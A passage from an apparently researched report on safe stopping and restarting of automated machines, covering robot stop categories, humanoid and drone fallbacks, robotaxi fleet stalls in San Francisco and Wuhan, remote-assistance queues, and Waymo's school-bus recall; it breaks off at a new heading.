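In April 2026, SAE proposed revising the guidance's entry on vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. It noted that the regulation did not require reports of stops in unsafe places, and argued that the guidance should therefore not ask for them. It made the same argument about conflicts with other road users while a vehicle is on its way to a stop.

The working group largely took that course. In a July revision listed by GlobalAutoRegs, it removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place and added a different example of a failure, in which the system doesn't reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. The group postponed to its next phase the question of what to do when a stopping place may have contributed to a collision.

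This brings back the circularity that worried Smith. If a manufacturer states in its safety case that the car will stop in its lane after a certain fault, then a stop in the fast lane of a motorway counts as a success and needs no report under this heading. An approval authority could reject such a safety case, but it would have to notice the problem on paper, before any car had stopped there.

Regulators would discover the problem slowly from crash reports alone. In the invented motorway example, stopping in the lane for 20 minutes carries a risk of 1,020 in a million, so about 1,000 cars would stop there for each serious crash. Requiring a report of every stop in a live motorway lane would give regulators far more data. SAE is right that this needs a definition of an unsafe stopping place, and a good definition would have to consider the type of road and the length of the stop. A simple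 list of reportable places would still be a workable start, since a company can easily tell from its records whether a car stopped in a live lane.

Governments have since reopened several of these questions. In September 2026, Canada proposed that the regulation should require a system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. Authorities could then examine that choice. The United Kingdom listed open questions about how to define the condition, how to assess its risk and what a manufacturer must do afterwards. Its paper lists collisions, faults and departures from the operational design domain among the reasons for such a stop. The forum's guidance could be adopted in March 2027 without settling any of these questions, and the group working on the next phase has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

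## Stopping robots, drones and walking machines

The designers of a robot arm bolted to a factory floor mainly have to decide how quickly it should stop and whether to cut its power, because the arm, unlike a self-driving car, doesn't have to find somewhere to stop.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories. The table follows the definitions in Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*

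| Stop category | How the machine stops | Power to the motors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | Off |
| 1 | It brakes under power | Off |
| 2 | It brakes under power | On |

A category 0 stop can take longer than a category 1 stop. Motor drives often perform a category 0 stop with a function called safe torque off, which keeps the drive from producing any turning force. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* explains that the motor then coasts, because the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to brake. If friction slows a cart from 1 m/s at 0.5 m/s², it coasts for two seconds and travels a metre. Powered braking at 2.5 m/s² would stop it in 0.4 seconds and 20 cm. The trade magazine Control Design therefore recommends category 1 for machines with a lot of inertia.

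Powered braking can fail. Many drives have a function called safe stop 1, which SEW-Eurodrive's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches to stop category 1. One version checks that the motor is slowing as planned, and another cuts the torque after a set time even if the machine is still moving.

Emergency and protective stops have different triggers, but the machine may brake the same way for both. An ABB robot manual, ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, allows category 0 or 1 for either. A protective stop can also be category 2 if a safety function checks that the robot stays still, but an emergency stop can't, because it has to end with the power off. An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching the button, so engineers treat it as a supplement to protective stops. An emergency stop stays in force until a person resets it.

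### Simple circuits, built twice

Engineers keep stop circuits simple so that they can list the ways each part could fail and look up how often it fails. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an example from Siemens, their employer. An emergency-stop button signals a safety controller, which opens two contactors (heavy-duty switches) on the power supply. Either contactor can cut the power alone, so the machine still stops if one sticks. The circuit's self-checks detect at least 99% of dangerous faults. Siemens calculates 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours for the whole chain, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous operation.

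Building a circuit twice helps less than it would if the two copies always failed independently, because the same heat or manufacturing defect could affect both. Suppose a contactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck when someone needs it. If two contactors failed independently, both would be stuck one time in a million. If a tenth of all failures affect both, the cautious figure Ding and colleagues use, both will be stuck about one time in 10,000.

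The standard ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions from performance level a to performance level e, the strictest. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours and level e fewer than one per ten million. Engineers set the required performance level for each function by asking how badly the hazard could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. They then have to show that the circuit meets that level.

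ISO revised its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to SICK's *More safety for humans and machines*, the old edition often required performance level d for every safety function, while the new one sets a separate level for each. Very weak robots now usually need only level b, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Level b allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as level d.

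### How far away a person must be

A protective stop has to begin early enough for the robot to be standing still before a person reaches it. The person keeps walking while the system reacts and while the robot brakes. The robot travels at full speed during the reaction and at half its speed, on average, while braking. If *v*ₕ and *v*ᵣ are the speeds of the person and the robot, *t*₁ is the reaction time and *t*₂ is the braking time, the distance they need is

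*S* = *v*ₕ × (*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ × *t*₁ + ½ × *v*ᵣ × *t*₂

For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a robot moving at 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking time of 0.4 seconds, this gives

*S* = 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 metres

The person covers most of the distance, so faster braking helps mainly by giving them less time to approach. The table varies the robot's speed and holds the reaction time and braking rate constant.

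| Robot's speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 0.58 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.80 m | 0.30 m | 1.10 m |
| 2 m/s | 1.44 m | 1.00 m | 2.44 m |

A robot can therefore keep working as someone approaches if it slows down enough at each distance. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring.

The real distance also needs allowances for errors. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people, writes the whole sum as

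*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*d + *Z*r

The first three terms are how far the person moves, how far the robot moves during the reaction, and how far it moves while braking. *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor responds, and the two *Z* terms cover errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot. ISO (2025) moved most of that specification's requirements into the second part of the revised ISO 10218. Separation distance now has its own normative annex, Annex L, which a company must follow to claim compliance.

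A more general standard, ISO 13855, covers where to put light curtains and similar safeguards. Drives and Controls gives the formula in the 2024 edition as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *D*DS + *Z*

*K* is the speed at which a person approaches, *T* is the total time the machine takes to stop, and the other terms are allowances for reach and other factors. The result must be at least 100 mm. The earlier formula that Ding and colleagues use adds an allowance of 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 mm for a light curtain that detects objects 30 mm across.

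*K* × *T* covers only the person's movement. That is enough for a stationary press, but a walking robot may be approaching the curtain from the other side, so Ding and colleagues add the two speeds together.

### Arms that hold a load or a person

A robot arm carrying a sheet of glass may drop it if a stop cuts power to the arm's vacuum gripper. A raised arm can also fall once its motors lose torque, unless a mechanical brake holds it. Designers often use brakes that need electricity to stay open, so that they clamp when the power fails. Designers can also leave the gripper powered after the arm has stopped.

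The same brakes can make things worse for someone the arm has pinned against a table, because the stopped arm keeps pressing on them. Restarting it could move it the wrong way, so rescuers need a way to move it by hand. ISO 10218-2 has separate clauses on holding position, losing power and moving a robot without drive power, so a company has to deal with these cases as well as the stop.

### Humanoids that have to keep balancing

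Machine safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, which isn't true of a walking humanoid. Ding and colleagues call this mismatch the "fail-passive gap". The contactors in the Siemens example are easy to certify, but a humanoid needs software in their place to keep it upright. The stop then depends on the robot's control policy, which a stop circuit is supposed to bypass.

A walking robot may tip over if it brakes too sharply, so a harder stop isn't always safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on where it is in its stride. After it has stopped, a software fault or a push could still make it fall.

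Ding and colleagues tested a stop on a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that was moving cubes in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. They cut its connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in all 12 trials, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This shows that the method can work, but 12 successes are too few to show that it is reliable. A robot that fell in one out of five stops would still have about a 7% chance of staying upright in all 12.

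The slow stop also requires a lot of space. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response time at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.8 metres. Their total seems to use the wireless delay they measured, which was at most 39 milliseconds. But the safety link can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost. Using that figure raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds, in which the person walks about 2 metres. The robot's own travel adds to that distance.

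A standing robot can also hit someone by falling. One that is 1.7 metres tall may reach a person 1.7 metres away, so standing still at the 1.1 metres calculated earlier would not protect that person if the robot fell.

### Sitting down and kneeling

Sitting or kneeling reduces this danger. If a robot lowers its centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.4 metres, a fall releases less than half the energy, and the robot can't topple as far. Cutting power adds little risk once the robot sits stably, so sitting suits an emergency stop better than standing. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their standing stop to category 1, but a robot that needs power to stay upright seems closer to category 2, which an emergency stop can't use.

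Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a safety controller that the company added outside its humanoid robot, Digit. If communication with the controller failed, the robot fell. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which lets Digit come to a controlled stop before losing power. These changes, announced in March 2025, prevented a lost connection from causing a fall, but the company still kept its robots behind barriers.

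The next model, Digit 5, is supposed to work without them. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that it can move out of a person's way, stop, or sit down. In a promotional video described in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026), it drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief said the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". The robot therefore has to detect the person early enough to finish kneeling, and a video of one success doesn't show how often it does so. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain a bigger risk near people than similar wheeled robots.

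### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot could also avoid positions from which it can't stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise such positions on a Unitree G1. They simulated emergency stops from moments in the robot's normal work and recorded whether each stop ended in a stable stance without the robot falling or hitting anything. The network learned to predict the result so that it could trigger a stop before stopping became unsafe.

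The danger was highest when the robot was picking up or putting down an object. In most of the failed stops, its legs were still and its arms hit something on the way to their resting position. This happened because the stopping policy had learned to reach that position without taking the surroundings into account.

On five new runs with the real robot, the network correctly flagged 94% of the positions from which a stop would fail, but it also flagged 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, a stricter setting flagged 99.4% of the dangerous positions and 38% of the safe ones. That many false alarms would constantly interrupt the work.

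Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies SIL 2, a grade on another scale of safety reliability. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, wrote that a learned monitor doesn't by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. The later view is more convincing, because a percentage measured on one set of positions can't establish a failure rate for every floor and task. When the simulated floor had more grip than usual, the share of dangerous positions that the network detected fell from 89% to 75%, because the robot tripped in ways missing from the training data.

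### ISO 25785-1

No ISO standard yet covers how a balancing robot should stop. BSI explains that ISO's standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

The standard was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO. In January 2026, Europe started a project to adopt it, as DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* records. By mid-2026, ISO had begun consulting its committee on a fuller draft. That draft still faces further votes, so its requirements could change.

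Even when finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid in a home or shop. It will also cover only the robot itself, but ISO plans a second part on how to install one safely. A company that deploys humanoids today has to make its own safety case from standards written for other machines.

### A drone's fallbacks

When a drone can't carry on with its flight, its autopilot commonly offers four fallbacks, which require less and less of the drone:

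| Fallback | What must still work |
|---|---|
| Hold position | Full control, a position fix and battery power to hover |
| Return to base | Full control, navigation and enough battery for the trip |
| Land nearby | Enough lift for a controlled descent, a height estimate and clear ground |
| End the flight | The motor cut-off and, if fitted, a parachute |

The drone can't always work through these in order. If it is 4 km from base and flies at 16 m/s, it needs just over four minutes to return, so with three minutes of battery left it should land nearby while it can still choose the spot. If it has lost its position fix, it can't hold position accurately or navigate home. Ending the flight is the last resort because the drone falls on whatever is below, but that may still be better than letting it fly out of control towards an airport.

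### When a drone cuts its motors too early

A drone should cut its motors once it has landed, but if it does so in flight, it will crash. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their propellers in midair within minutes of each other during tests in Oregon. They were at 217 and 183 feet, but faulty lidar readings indicated that they had landed, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 217 feet takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 80 mph.

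Claims Journal attributed the bad readings to a software update that made the sensors more prone to error in rain. The NTSB's probable cause statement, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, mentions the update but not rain. Amazon separately reported that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor on its drones.

Earlier Amazon drones had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* reported that Amazon had removed them from the MK30. If the software had required both a pressed switch and a low altitude reading before it cut the motors, the lidar error alone would not have brought the drones down.

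A drone in flight should cut its motors only when independent sensors agree that it has landed. In a factory stop circuit, by contrast, either of two contactors can cut the power alone, because a needless stop usually wastes only some time. In June 2019, an experimental passenger aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences was landing without a crew when vibration triggered its ground-sensing system. The system slowed the rotors and the aircraft crashed, the NTSB found.

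### Landing after hitting a cable

Amazon also has a fallback it calls "safe contingent landing" for landing away from base. It tested this in Oregon in February 2025 by putting a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the MK30 but hurt nobody, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025).

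On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone hit an internet cable in Waco, Texas, while climbing away from a delivery. Jack Daleo, writing for the aviation magazine *Flying*, reported that it then made a safe contingent landing. Only one propeller was damaged, according to VCPost's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025). Landing at once was probably the right choice, because returning to base with a damaged propeller would have meant flying over more houses.

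In a similar but worse collision a year later, on 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone in a Detroit suburb hit a fibre-optic cable after a delivery and lost a propeller. It came down on the roof of a neighbour's outbuilding and got tangled in power lines, and the electricity company had to cut power to a nearby home to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. Nobody was hurt.

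Federal regulators have opened an investigation, as Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. If the drone could still steer after it lost the propeller, Amazon needs to improve how its drones choose a landing place. If it couldn't, a better choice would not have helped, and the drone would have needed to detect the cable before hitting it or keep enough control with one propeller missing.

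## When stopping is the hazard: stalled fleets and remote assistance

Hundreds of robotaxis can stop at once because the cars in a fleet run the same software and rely on the same network and staff. A damaged drone usually comes down alone, and one crew can collect it.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars in a city, and each is stuck 0.1% of the time. If the cars get stuck for unrelated reasons, about one is stuck at any moment. If they always get stuck for the same reason, the whole fleet is stuck at once for nearly nine hours a year. Engineers call the second case a common-cause failure. The average time stuck per car is the same in both cases, so a company that tracks only that average won't notice the difference. The two contactors in a factory stop circuit carry the same risk, because one cause can make both fail.

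When many cars stop for the same reason, each stop is also more dangerous because the cars wait longer for help. In the earlier example of a car that loses the sensors on one side, a recovery crew arrives in 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together and ten crews each clear three cars an hour, the last car waits 200 minutes. The table applies the same invented risks, in millionths, to both waits.

| Option | One car, 20 minutes | Last of 100 cars, 200 minutes |
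|---|---|---|
| Quiet street: stop in the lane | 5 | 41 |
| Quiet street: drive to a parking space | 11 | 20 |
| Motorway: stop in the lane | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| Motorway: pull onto the shoulder | 140 | 500 |
| Motorway: leave at the next exit | 252 | 270 |

The longer wait makes the parking space and the next exit the safest choices. Stopping rules designed for single breakdowns would therefore be wrong on both roads.

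### How remote assistance works

Many stops last only until a remote worker answers the car's question. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. When the driving software is uncertain, the car sends a request, and an agent replies with advice that the software can use or reject. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

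*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven American companies in its inquiry refused to disclose how often their remote agents help the cars. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how close a company is to running out of available agents.

The senator's office also criticises the differences in average one-way communication delay, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. The delay matters when someone is steering remotely, as Tesla's staff can at up to 10 mph, but much less when the car is stationary and may wait far longer for an agent to become free.

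Remote agents can also give wrong advice. According to the same report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Hurrying agents to shorten a queue could make such mistakes more common.

### How a queue forms

Suppose 20 agents spend 30 seconds on each request, so they clear 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A new request then waits 600 / 40 = 15 minutes. If requests fall back to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by 10 a minute, so it takes another hour to clear. Ten more agents would have prevented the queue from forming.

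This assumes a very large fleet. In a smaller one, the queue eventually stops growing because a waiting car makes no new requests. Suppose 800 cars each need to ask something after every ten minutes of driving. At first they send 80 requests a minute to the same 20 agents. The queue settles when about half the cars are waiting at any moment, for about ten minutes each. If each car needed to ask only after every 20 minutes of driving, the agents could just about keep up, most of the waiting would disappear, and several hundred more cars would be moving.

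### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation that it is safe to go and wait until a remote agent answers. This rule makes sense for one car at one dark junction, because a short wait does little harm and a second opinion may prevent a crash.

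That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the requests for confirmation spiked, a backlog formed, and cars blocked streets while they waited. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said that the cars had coped at first and that the overload grew towards evening, the Voice of San Francisco reported.

Waymo's data include 1,593 stoppages, which KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes as lasting two minutes or more. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average. KQED and others reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, apparently mistaking the number of stoppages for the number of cars.

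At least three of the stalled cars directly obstructed emergency crews, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the delay on the same surge in remote assistance requests that had stalled its cars. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, as he recounts in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo paused the service, told its cars to park and brought them back to their depots in waves. Its roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and first responders moved two more.

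Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connection. Waymo blamed an overload of requests, which is more likely to be right, since the company can see its own queue and has little to gain from this explanation. But Waymo hasn't published the length of the queue or the waiting times. It initially withheld the number of stoppages as a trade secret, and at the hearing it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

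Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is only partly convincing, because although the cars did what their designers intended, the designers also chose to let a car wait in the road for as long as remote assistance takes to answer.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline dispatchers further and created a system for prioritising problems. It did not say how many staff it had added.

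The software change probably helps most, because it reduces the number of questions. It also removes a safety check, and Waymo hasn't published how well its cars handle dark signals without confirmation. A company could keep more of the check by having an agent confirm once that the signals in a district are out, then sharing that answer with every car there. Each car would still have to judge the traffic at its own junction.

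Waymo's cars have been stranded for other reasons since then. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July weekend. Waymo put fewer cars on the road before the storm of 18 November, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several still got stuck in the floods, but having fewer cars on the road limits how many can need rescue.

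### Cars that block one another

Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

Suppose car A can't leave a junction because car B has stopped in the lane beyond it, and both are waiting for a remote agent to answer. If the agent answers A first, A still can't move. If A then has to send a new request, it goes to the back of the queue and may wait another 15 minutes. If the agent answers B first, both cars can leave.

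Answering requests in order of arrival can therefore waste the agents' time when they are busiest. A better system would start with the cars that block an ambulance, a railway crossing or the most other vehicles. Smith has seen requests handled poorly elsewhere in the industry, and he suspects that this could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. Waymo's new priority system might address the problem, but the company hasn't explained how it ranks requests.

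### The Wuhan failure

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that some of the cars left their passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic. One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He told Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, that he could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Waiting in the stopped car was also unsafe.

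The official cause has not been published. On the first night, police suspected a "system failure". The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) noted in late July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed the details, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Apollo Go had not disclosed them either.

The most specific account, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, attributes the failure to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made each car stop where it was. The article gives no source for this, but Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also considered a communication failure more likely than a fault in the driving software, and an automated message in the stranded passenger's car cited a "network issue". The account is plausible,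 since a lost connection would explain why so many cars stopped together, but it is unconfirmed.

Reports also disagree about collisions. Police said nobody was hurt. Wang mentions videos of some of the cars being hit from behind, and 凤凰网 refers to several rear-end collisions. CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* repeats another publication's figure of at least three accidents. None of them cites an official count. The police statement could still be accurate if the collisions were minor.

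Regulators responded nationally. Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, which relies on unnamed sources, reported that three government agencies told cities to review their robotaxi programmes. The authorities also suspended Apollo Go's service in Wuhan and stopped issuing new licences, so companies couldn't add cars or expand to new cities. The industry-wide review ended in late June, and some cities began issuing permits again. By August, people could order Apollo Go cars in a few outer districts of Wuhan.

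China has also issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to 凤凰网, the version submitted for approval in June required a car to handle the situation by itself when its connection is unstable or remote assistance fails. TechNode reported that the final text also covers remote assistance.

### Fallbacks that work without a network

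A car that loses its connection can often still see, steer and brake. Zhu argues that the cars in Wuhan should ideally have pulled over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic. Several American companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull off the road when they can't reach remote staff in time.

The same fallback could cover slow replies. If a car had no reply after 60 seconds, for instance, it could leave the junction, park, and spend the rest of a 15-minute wait at the kerb. But it would have to leave without the confirmation it was waiting for, so designers need to give it a movement it can make safely unaided, such as turning into a side street. After a collision, the car should stay where it is, as the Cruise crash showed.

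Smith suggests that a car belongs in Level 3, with the systems that rely on a person, rather than Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't.

### Staggered stops and spare staff

If a lost connection doesn't affect the driving, the cars don't all have to stop at once. Suppose 100 cars finish their current trips at an even rate over 20 minutes and then park. The city has to find space for five cars a minute instead of 100 together, and no passenger is stranded on an elevated road.

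If a cyber-attack or a faulty software update makes it dangerous to keep driving, every affected car has to stop immediately, without staggering the stops. A company can limit the damage from a faulty update by installing each new update on a few cars first.

Spare staff help with overloads but not with lost connections. To handle a surge of 60 requests a minute, the company in the queue example needs at least 30 agents, though 20 are enough on an ordinary day. It could train other employees to step in during emergencies. It should also keep separate staff for the emergency hotline, so that requests from cars can't delay calls from firefighters.

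Shanghai's October 2026 measures require at least one remote safety officer for each driverless test or demonstration car, or one for every three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide to the country's rules. At one for every three, Waymo's 3,000 cars would need 1,000 people instead of 70. The jobs may differ, because Waymo's agents only answer requests. Still, at that ratio, a queue can form only if more than a third of the fleet requests help at the same time. Shanghai also requires companies to send someone to a stuck car within 15 minutes.

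Companies could test their capacity before an emergency. Koopman suggests mock disaster drills with city officials. A paper co-written by the law professor Matthew Wansley and quoted by Smart Cities Dive argues that regulators should require robotaxi companies to take part in simulated emergencies. A drill would also give regulators an estimate of the waiting times that companies decline to publish.

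### California's April 2026 rules

California approved new rules on 28 April 2026 that deal directly with emergency crews. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the main requirements, some of which take effect in stages:

- Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.
- Local emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars. The company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message, and no more cars may enter.
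- First responders must have access to a manual override so that they can move a car themselves.
- Remote staff must meet new standards for qualifications and training.

The two-minute limit seems to apply only to the company's instruction, not to the time its cars take to leave. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised its definition of an avoidance area to match the underlying law, which requires a manufacturer to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A car stuck in traffic could therefore still be inside long after the two minutes are up.

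Waiting 30 seconds for an answer is a huge improvement on waiting 53 minutes, but the San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them. The instruction to leave an area also depends on the cars' connection, so it would fail in the kind of outage that 凤凰网 describes in Wuhan. The manual override would still work, but only for one car at a time.

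The department's announcement includes no minimum number of remote staff, but the rules require companies to report when a car gets stuck, which could reveal a shortage of staff. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says each report must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at the same time.

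However, the rules count a car as immobilised only if it stops in an active lane, can't continue driving and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. A car that waits 15 minutes for advice and then drives off doesn't count. Of the 1,593 stoppages in the San Francisco blackout, about 64 ended with someone retrieving or moving the car, so about 96% would probably go unreported.

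## Deciding when operation may resume, for one machine and for a fleet

Most of the cars that stopped in the San Francisco blackout eventually drove on by themselves. A stopped machine needs a rule for starting again, because restarting too early brings back the danger the stop was meant to end.

### Latched stops

The emergency stop on a factory robot is latched, meaning it stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. Under IEC 60204-1, the standard that defines the stop categories, resetting the emergency stop must not itself restart the machine. Restarting therefore requires resetting the stop, usually by twisting or pulling the button, and then giving a separate start command.

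Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button and reaches into the robot's cell to free a jammed part. A colleague on the other side, who can't see the worker, twists the button back out. If that alone restarted the robot's program, the arm would move while the worker's hand was in the way. Requiring a separate start command gives the colleague another chance to check the cell, and designers can put the start control where the operator can see the whole cell.

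A car can't use this arrangement for every stop, because it would need a person to release it after each red light. Instead, its planner decides many times a second whether to move, and the car sets off as soon as moving scores better than waiting. A long stop therefore gives it many chances to make a mistake. If the car makes ten decisions a second and each has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly choosing to move, it has an 18% chance of setting off too early during a 20-second stop.

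Errors like these tend to last for several seconds, so requiring the car to reach the same decision five times in a row would filter out few of them. Designers could instead make the release depend on the reason for the stop. A car that stopped for flashing red lights would stay stopped until the lights went off, even if moving scored well in the meantime. It would also need another means of release in case a vehicle broke down with its lights still flashing, such as approval from a remote agent who had looked at the scene.

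### The school-bus recall

In most situations, American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to the filing, while a car was yielding to a school bus, its software could determine that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and so make it drive on.

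These features were not new, but the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. This change to one part of the software broke a stop that depended on another part. If the cars had been required to wait until the lights were off and the arm was in, a wrong prediction would not have let them go.

This is the clearest published case of a goal about progress overriding a stop, although the goal concerned other vehicles' progress, not the car's own. The filing doesn't establish whether engineers wrote the priority as a rule or the software learned it from a reward.

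Waymo updated all 3,067 affected driving systems between 5 and 17 November 2025, so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 citations but no collisions linked to the defect.

But the violations continued. The Austin school district reported another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, and the NTSB is investigating one from 12 January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of the 19 violations the district documented, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing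 it.

The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. If 20 incidents happened in those two months and 25 in the following eleven, the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 2. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. Still, the later incidents show that the fix was incomplete or that the cars had another fault with the same result.

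In November 2026, Waymo recalled its software over another failure of this sort. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed a traffic officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the car probably treated losing sight of the signal as permission to go. A car should keep following an officer's last instruction until it gets a new one, from the officer or from a remote agent who can see the junction.

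### Moving again after a collision

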